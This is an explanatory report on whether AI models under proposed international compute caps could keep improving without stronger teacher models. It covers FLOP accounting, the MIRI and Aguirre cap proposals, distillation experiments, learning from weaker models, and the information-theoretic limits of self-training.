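# Can AI models under a compute cap keep improving without a stronger teacher?

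## What does it mean for a capped model to improve without a stronger teacher?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups that fear a catastrophe from very capable AI have proposed one, usually as part of an international agreement. A cap would not by itself limit how capable models become, because developers can get more out of the same computation with better methods and better data. Much of that better data now comes from larger models, which write or grade the text that smaller models learn from. If nobody may train the larger model, the developer of a capped model (one trained within the limit) has to find good data elsewhere, and an obvious candidate is the capped model's own output.

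### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are a large set of numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Training adjusts these numbers.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A pretrained model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts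 more probable. This does not require an example answer to copy. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, used a simple form of reinforcement learning to train models to decide which database entry a name refers to. For example, a model had to decide whether "Mercury", in a sentence about an 88-day orbit, is the planet, the chemical element or the singer. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm scored each attempt in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With one success in four attempts, the success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. The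 researchers therefore kept only the names that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

### What FLOP measure

Training computation is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about 4 more. Hence the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

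C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Writing text requires only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Haffoudhi and colleagues also use 6 FLOP for training and 2 for generation. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, and three times as much to learn from an answer of that length.

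### The proposed caps

The strictest of the detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would monitor them. By the rule of thumb, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model of 8 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens.

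Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, would set the limit a thousand times higher. The example scheme in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and requires developers to register runs above 10²⁵. It also limits the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international control of AI and found a numerical ceiling in four: MIRI's, Aguirre's, one of 10²⁵ by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and one of 10²⁷ by Miotti and colleagues.

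Existing laws also use thresholds, but to trigger duties. In the European Union, a provider may keep training a general-purpose model past 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model is then presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider must test it and report serious incidents.

Some known models show how far apart the two main proposals are. The figures for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Those for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B come from MIRI's draft.

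| Training computation (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI: approval and monitoring begin |
| 7.5 × 10²² | The Commission's example with 3.8 billion parameters |
| 10²³ | MIRI: ceiling for post-training |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI: ceiling for training |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| about 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| about 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ceiling; Aguirre: registration begins |
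| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues: ceiling |

All four named models date from 2024 or 2025, and all four exceed MIRI's ceiling. Aguirre's ceiling would let a developer train Llama 3.1 405B about 26 times. "Capped model" therefore means something very different in the two schemes. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters are fairly direct evidence about MIRI's cap, but applying them to Aguirre's requires a long extrapolation.

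MIRI's draft treaty also bans research that would make training general-purpose AI much more effective, and it limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend continues, a fixed compute cap would soon do much less to limit capability. A developer who discovered a very effective way for capped models to teach themselves might therefore not be allowed to use it. Whether capped models could improve this way is a separate question from whether the treaty would allow it, and it has to be answered first, because the case for restricting such research depends partly on how well it would work.

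### Teachers and loops

A teacher is a model whose outputs or judgements developers use to train another model, the student. Distillation is training the student to imitate the teacher. Haffoudhi and colleagues distilled a teacher of 26 billion parameters into students of 0.6 to 4 billion in two ways. In the first, the student learned from worked answers that the teacher had written. In the second, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied the probabilities that the student should have given at each token. It is easy to miss that the second method is distillation, because the student writes all the text it trains on.

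A self-training loop replaces the teacher with the model itself. The model generates data, some process selects part of it, developers train the model on that part, and the cycle repeats. Within the loop, a proposer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier judges the attempts. One model can fill all three roles, or people and ordinary software can fill some of them.

The verifier matters most for what follows. Sometimes the solver's work gets a check from outside the model, or an outside check: a computer runs the program it wrote, a proof checker goes through its proof line by line, or someone compares its answer with a known one. In a closed loop, there is no outside check, and the model judges its own work.

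The research literature uses "self-improvement" more loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process that is autonomous, meaning it runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuous, meaning each round builds on the results of earlier ones. This definition explicitly permits teacher models, so a system can count as self-improving even if a much larger model writes all its training material. The label alone therefore does not show whether a method would still work under a compute cap.

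A better test is to ask what a loop takes from outside. There are four main possibilities:

- **Human text.** Every language model discussed so far began with pretraining on large amounts of it, and a cap on computation leaves it available.
- **Human-written problems**, such as examination questions or programming exercises. A problem without its solution gives the solver something to practise on but gives the verifier nothing.
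- **An outside check.** A stock of problems with known answers supplies both problems and checks. A proof checker supplies checks for problems that nobody has solved yet.
- **A stronger model.** Only this one is missing when a capped model has to improve without a stronger teacher.

This makes the question narrower than it may sound, since it excludes only a stronger teacher and allows other outside help. A capped model that practises on a million human-written mathematics problems, with a proof checker to mark its work, still has no stronger teacher in the relevant sense.

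A stronger model can also enter through any of the three roles. Even if the capped model writes every answer, the loop has a stronger teacher if a larger model grades the answers or sets the problems. A stronger model can also enter before the loop begins. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text for pretraining. Its makers used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of sample pages, then trained a filter on the ratings. People wrote the pages, but ratings from a model with 70 billion parameters helped determine which ones were kept. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size passes MIRI's ceiling after 2.4 trillion training tokens, fewer than the Commission's small example received.

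Self-distillation is a borderline case that counts as improving without a stronger teacher. As Haffoudhi and colleagues describe it, the teacher is the student model itself with privileged information. For example, the teaching copy might be given the correct answer while the learning copy is not. The teacher's advantage comes from this extra information, not from additional training, so the source of the information is what matters for a cap.

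### Would stronger teachers really disappear?

A cap removes stronger teachers only if it covers the teacher as well as the student, and the proposals differ on this. Aguirre's accounting is the more thorough, because he counts every computation that could have affected the model, including the computation behind any AI-written data. He traces this back recursively until he reaches material that a human has significantly changed. For a distilled model, Keep the Future Human adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. A student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore over the limit before its own training begins. A teacher at 5 × 10²⁶ could still legally train a student at 10²⁵. That would help the student, but it could not improve the best capped models, because no stronger model is permitted to teach them.

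The European Commission's guidelines do the opposite. They exclude the compute used to train teacher models for distillation and reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. This may be tolerable in a law that only imposes duties above a compute threshold, but it would create a large loophole in a cap unless the same law also stopped the teacher's training.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, at first covered any model distilled from one above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the definition of distillation included training on the larger model's output. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law no longer contains the rule on distilled models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act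 for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A capped model could also have a hidden teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer who trains a model above a threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. A true cap would make training the larger model illegal, but the violation would still have to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a standard AI chip. At half its nominal speed, a cluster of 10,000 would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days but would need more than six years to perform 10²⁷. Secret teachers are therefore a much greater worry under a low cap than under a high one.

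The most serious difficulty is the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, and Scher and colleagues concede that preventing their use is not feasible. Their draft agreement also lets companies keep running existing AI services. It does restrict further training, because any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which has the lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

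So old models could probably still be used as teachers under MIRI's treaty. Neither its definitions nor its article on training counts a teacher's computation toward the student's. Officials would see the training data of every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse one that relied on an old model's output, or leave distillation off the list of approved techniques. Nobody would check smaller runs. Some of the old models' writing is also on the public web, mixed with human text. The European Commission says it doesn't count publicly accessible synthetic data (text written by models) because developers may be unable to tell it apart from the rest.

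Unlike today's teachers, an old teacher barely improves. Its students can approach its level, and perhaps pass it in some areas, but next year they will still be learning from much the same model. How long it stays useful depends on how fast capped models catch up. If the computation required kept falling threefold each year, a model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, after a little over three years. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop that trend, and the better it worked, the longer old teachers would keep their lead.

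If people obey Aguirre's scheme, then, capped models will have no stronger teacher. Under MIRI's, that becomes true only later, once capped models have learned what they can from older, frozen ones. The central question is the same under both schemes, because a frozen teacher only delays the point at which capped models must improve on their own.

### What would count as "keep improving"?

A capped model can mean a single model or a succession of them. A single model has a fixed allowance of computation, and training must stop once its developers have used it. A succession of models could go further if each new one were trained from scratch within the cap on its predecessor's output, after that output had been checked. It then matters whether the predecessor's computation counts toward the successor's cap, and Aguirre's recursive accounting would normally include it.

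The phrase also covers three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the model does better on unseen problems after one round of training on its own selected output. Comparing its performance before and after that round is enough to establish this.

A stronger claim is that a model improves over several rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced. Yang and colleagues include this continuity in their definition. A large gain in the first round is weak evidence for the claim, because that round may only teach the model to format its answers properly or to use what it already knew more reliably, and neither can happen many times. Later rounds can also do harm, since repeated training on model output can reduce a model's accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Evidence for the stronger claim therefore has to include scores from every round.

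The strongest claim is that the model keeps improving without a plateau. No finite experiment can prove this, because a curve that is still rising after five rounds may flatten at the sixth. Experiments can show where particular loops flattened, and theory can help explain why, including whether the obstacle was the model, the supply of problems or the quality of the checks. Whether improvement plateaus also matters for policy, because a regulator could set a cap with enough margin to absorb one gain of known size, but continued improvement would eventually use up any margin.

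## How much does a smaller model gain from a stronger teacher?

How much capped models would lose without stronger teachers depends on how much those teachers help small models now. Developers have measured this by training one copy of a small model to imitate a teacher and another by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In the best-known comparisons, imitation gave higher scores, often with much less computation. But those comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher, and other experiments have improved models with data from models that were no stronger.

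### Why imitation is efficient

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token solution to a maths problem and reaches the wrong answer. A pass-or-fail reward gives reinforcement learning at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, and does not show which step went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by playing without a coach, where players find out who won but not which moves decided the game.

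As *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out, reinforcement learning also typically needs eight or more attempts at each problem. If all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, and the problems it never solves may be the ones it most needs to learn.

A teacher provides a signal at every token. In off-policy distillation, the student copies the teacher's answers and so sees only the situations a good solver gets into. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice in recovering. On-policy distillation avoids this: the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, uses this score for each token:

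score = ln(p_teacher) − ln(p_student)

The two p's are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token the student wrote. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.6, the score is about +0.2.

In one of the company's examples, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token in the attempt equally.

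### The direct comparisons

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the best-known comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 800,000 samples generated with its much larger model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

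Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, this time with on-policy distillation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong American school students), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
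|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, starting point | 55.0 | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek's distillation also required little compute to train the student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 samples contain around 4 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's treaty. A developer with saved answers from an old model could therefore get a gain of this size from a run too small to be monitored.

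Reinforcement learning was less dependable on small models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. A small model may need strong training in a subject before it can learn from its own attempts. A slightly newer 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on the same test.

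In the Qwen experiment, reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and distillation took 1,800. Both started from a version of the model that the team had already distilled off-policy. The reinforcement learning run had therefore also benefited from a teacher, so the gap between the two results probably understates how much teachers contributed overall.

The Qwen team also reports pass@64, the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged, at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. The team concludes that a teacher expands the range of solutions a student can find. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each rise is one extra problem, which is weak evidence compared with the large differences in average scores.

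Even the small student model in this experiment would have exceeded MIRI's compute ceiling. The Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters like the student. The 4-billion-parameter version would have stayed under the ceiling.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab as independent confirmation of the Qwen result, but the company reproduced only the distillation half. For its comparison with reinforcement learning, it used Qwen's published figure. In the distillation run, its 8-billion-parameter student went from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that reaching 70% through more off-policy distillation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. It calculated compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used Qwen3-8B,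 which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student and was trained from the same pretrained model, so its whole advantage came from post-training.

Another experiment suggests that part of a teacher's benefit is speed. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and rose from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates. With reinforcement learning alone, the student reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. On a set of logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers had first trained both teachers by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, so the students' gains still depended on that slower training.

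Benchmarks like these exaggerate the general benefit because developers often choose a teacher's samples to suit the skills being tested. Epoch AI found only patchy evidence across broader sets of abilities. It guesses, with low confidence, that imitating stronger models reduces the computation needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. If "several-fold" means three to six times, the gain from a stronger teacher equals between one year and a little over a year and a half of general progress in training methods, at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use. However, the teacher's contribution is hard to separate from that progress, which includes better distillation.

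### Counting the teacher's own training

None of these comparisons charges the student for the teacher's training. Researchers at Apple did so for pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. From the results they fitted an equation for the student's cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. With the usual approximations, the full cost of distillation is:

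C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student to match, and the third is the compute for training the teacher.

Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, the developer could have trained the student without a teacher on about 880 billion tokens.

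Busbridge and colleagues found that direct training works better than distillation when the compute budget has to cover a teacher that will serve only one student. They think this should be expected, since otherwise going through another model would beat training on the data itself. Distillation works better if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, direct training catches up even if the teacher's compute isn't counted.

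They also found that a better teacher does not always produce a better student. When the teacher is too strong, the student can no longer match its predictions closely, and the student's own results get worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it limits how much a small capped model could gain from a teacher far above the cap.

The result matters for Aguirre's scheme, which counts a teacher's computation toward every student's total. Sharing one teacher among many students would reduce the computation actually used, but it would not lower any student's official total. A developer at the cap would therefore do better, at least in pretraining, to use the whole allowance on the model itself.

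This assumes there is enough text to train on. Using 10²⁷ FLOP to train an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 20,000 trillion tokens, more than 500 times what Qwen3 was trained on. A developer training a small model under a high cap would run out of human text long before reaching the cap, and a teacher could still be worth the compute it requires.

The equation also does not cover reasoning skills learned in post-training, where the gains from R1 were large. DeepSeek did not test how well the 32-billion-parameter student could have done with as much extra training of its own as R1 received.

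### Learning from models that are no stronger

A teacher can be useful without being larger than its student or better overall. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many leading developers now make several copies of one model, train each by reinforcement learning in a single field such as mathematics or programming, and then distil them all into one student of the same size. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 this way, and Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers under a compute cap could still use this method if the specialists and the student all fitted within the cap. But the specialists gain their skill through reinforcement learning, so distilling them combines what self-training has already achieved and cannot replace it.

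In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report a more surprising result with teachers weaker than the student. They used preference tuning, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same question. They propose that the student can improve even when both answers are worse than its own, because the difference between them still indicates how to improve.

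A toy experiment shows how this works. A model with 3 billion parameters put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to use more headings and went well past three. Preference training may therefore also push a trait past the point where it is useful.

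In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average to 63.4. The original Tülu recipe, which used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as judge, reached 63.0.

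However, the 3-billion-parameter teacher was not really weaker than the student. Its average was 57.5, slightly above the student's, and it scored 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics, where the student scored 31.2. Grade-school mathematics provides a clearer example of learning from weaker teachers. The student improved from 76.0 to 79.8 with two even smaller teachers, the better of which scored 66.2.

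The version closest to self-training produced a much smaller gain. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average by 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers without the comparison lowered the average to 62.7, so the contrast with a weaker model seems to carry some information.

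There is also reason to doubt that such gains would add up over many rounds. Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier mathematically, writing α for how closely a model agrees with the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork. The useful part of the training signal is:

(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²)

The first factor is the gap between the two teachers, and the second shrinks as the student improves. With the same teachers, a student at 0.9 gets a quarter of the useful signal that a student at 0.5 gets. The teachers' errors add noise, which can eventually outweigh the signal. In the language-model experiments, too, widening the gap between teachers stopped helping once the gap exceeded about half a point on a five-point quality scale.

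A developer could use this method under any compute cap, because it would always have weaker models. But the best results came from a student that had already trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, and those results may partly reflect abilities that the earlier training had left unused.

### Stronger models as engineers

A stronger model can also help by doing the work of an AI engineer, without supplying text to imitate. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-27B. An "improver" could retrain the model or rewrite its harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. In some runs the improver was Qwen itself, and each new version became the improver for the next round. In others it was GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, two much stronger OpenAI models. Each run had ten rounds of up to three hours.

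When the improver had a broad goal but no benchmark results to guide it, Qwen did best on the main measure for each goal:

| Goal and test | Start | Qwen improves itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Using tools: Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge: SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |

The stronger models used little of their time. Sol stopped after little more than an hour in each of these runs and Astra after four or five, while Qwen worked for about 25 hours or more. Neither OpenAI model changed Qwen's parameters, so these runs did not test distillation. They mostly show that a more capable model does not necessarily make better use of an open-ended assignment.

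The differences are also small and uneven. Qwen's gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to two of the 89 tasks. The run that raised Qwen's knowledge score by 6 points cut its GPQA score by 12. When the improvers could see benchmark results, Sol brought Qwen to 70.0% on AIME 2026, while Qwen brought itself to 60.0%, and both OpenAI models were better improvers than Qwen on SimpleQA.

One of Qwen's runs is more relevant to capped models. Qwen first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82 to 85. The improved system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained itself on them, reaching 88. These two successive gains without a stronger improver are encouraging, but both came from one run on one test.

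### The strongest model has no stronger teacher

History gives a simple reason to think that capped models could keep improving without stronger teachers. The strongest model in the world at any time has no stronger model to teach its successor, yet a better model soon replaces it.

The strongest public model can have a stronger, unreleased teacher. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. But the unreleased model had no stronger teacher, so the same argument applies to it.

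The weakness is that compute grew at the same time. In a 2025 joint analysis, researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI estimated that pretraining compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods add another threefold gain. Together these multiply to a yearly gain of 12 to 15 times. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for only about two fifths of that gain, and a compute cap would stop the rest.

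Even the part due to methods might slow down. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their computation for experiments, and that some inventions save more computation in larger models. Developers who could not train large models would have less reason to look for such inventions and no way to test them at full size. Based on its own results, DeepSeek recommends distillation as economical in *DeepSeek-R1*, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

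OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the best evidence that progress does not always need much more computation. The 2025 analysis assumes that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o, with extra training that probably used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. A developer under a cap could take a step like that. Repeating it would be harder, because computation for this kind of training was then growing tenfold every three to five months. One tenfold increase from 10% would make this training as large as pretraining, and under a cap any further increase would have to take computation away from pretraining.

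## How can a model learn from data it generated itself?

A developer who has no stronger teacher can still have a model write problems and answers, then train it on them. One objection is that this can't add knowledge the model lacks, because everything it writes comes from its own parameters. A model that has never learned a compound's melting point, for example, will not learn it by writing about the compound.

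Li, Sun and Deng make this objection precise in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026). They use the data processing inequality, a theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the step before. Let X be the truth about some task, Zₜ the model after t rounds, and Dₜ the data it writes:

X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁

Mutual information, I(X; Z), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. For this chain, the theorem gives:

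I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

Therefore, no round of training can increase the model's information about the task, and in practice each round loses some because sampling and training are imperfect. Randomness in the model's writing does not help, because random choices carry no information about X.

An outside check breaks the chain. If S stands for its results, such as which programs ran correctly, the limit becomes:

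I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information the check adds about the task beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues conclude that generated data can improve a model only if such information enters the loop. The theorem is sound, but this conclusion is too strong, because a model can contain information that it is unable to use. Several experiments described below improved models by having them judge their own answers, which adds nothing to the last term except whatever a human put into the judging instructions.

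### What computation can add

The clues in a Sudoku puzzle determine the completed grid, so by Claude Shannon's definition of information, the solution adds none to the clues, but finding it still takes work. Suppose a model solves a thousand puzzles slowly, by trial and error, and then trains on the completed grids. It may learn patterns that let it solve the next puzzle much faster, without being told anything new.

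Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give essentially this reply in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They accept that a model with fixed parameters creates no new Shannon information when it acts as proposer, solver and verifier. But Shannon's measure ignores how much computation is required. A real learner has limited time and size, so some material looks like noise to it, and computation can turn that material into structure it can learn.

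They measure this structure with a quantity from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among all the programs P that a limited observer could run, take the one that minimises:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure. The second term measures how much of the data still looks random to this observer. A page filled with one repeated letter has low values for both. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity and looks entirely random, although a short program produced it. Good training data contains patterns that the learner doesn't yet know but can learn.

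Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and similar games. It started with the rules and no human games. The rules and the training method both have short descriptions, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it plays better than any human.

Many tasks are easier in one direction than in the other, and a proposer can use this to create hard problems with known answers. For example, differentiating a function is routine but integrating one can be hard, so a model can choose a function, differentiate it, and pose the result as an integration problem. Liu and colleagues studied programming tasks of this kind. The easy task is to predict a program's output from its input, and the harder ones are to find an input that produces a given output or to find the program that connects the two. They estimated that the tasks of finding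 the program contained by far the most learnable structure.

Harder problems are not always better, because if a problem is too far beyond the solver, the solution looks like noise and the solver learns nothing from it. When Liu and colleagues ran such a loop for many rounds, the amount of learnable structure in the data rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily. So a model can gain from its own computation, but the loop needs careful design to keep producing data the model can learn from.

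Computation also cannot supply arbitrary facts, such as last night's lottery numbers or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Such facts must already be in the model's parameters or somewhere the model can look them up. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess determine which moves win. Self-training should therefore work best in mathematics, programming and games, where answers follow from what the model already has, and worst where they depend on observation. For this reason, Liu and colleagues want self-training loops to search actively for outside documents, which a compute cap would not prevent.

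### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are better than its average and something picks those out. In a closed loop, the model itself picks them, so it has to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined this advantage as the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let f[g] stand for the same answers after verifier g has filtered or reweighted them:

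gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

If 40% of a model's answers are right but 55% of those that pass the filter are, the gap is 15 percentage points. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every math question and judged each answer once. With the more reliable judging methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. The weakest models, including one with 7 billion parameters, had no gap with almost any method. When one model judged another's answers, a more capable verifier widened the gap and a more capable solver narrowed it, because a good solver's mistakes are harder to spot.

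They also tried small Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Checking a completed grid is easy in principle, but a 7-billion-parameter model solved only 2% of the puzzles and could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and about 26% of the answers it kept were right. A task that is easy to check in theory therefore doesn't help a model unless the model can do the checking.

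On factual questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point at every size they tested. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell a true statement from a false one before they could answer the corresponding question. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their recall much more than their recognition. So a factual gap does exist, but mainly for facts a model has half learned. On winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never became reliable at both recognition and recall.

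The two results are compatible because a filter can only keep answers that the solver has written. A model might recognise the right name but never produce it. Davidson and colleagues also found a danger in using a model to check facts. After they retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and old answers when used as verifiers.

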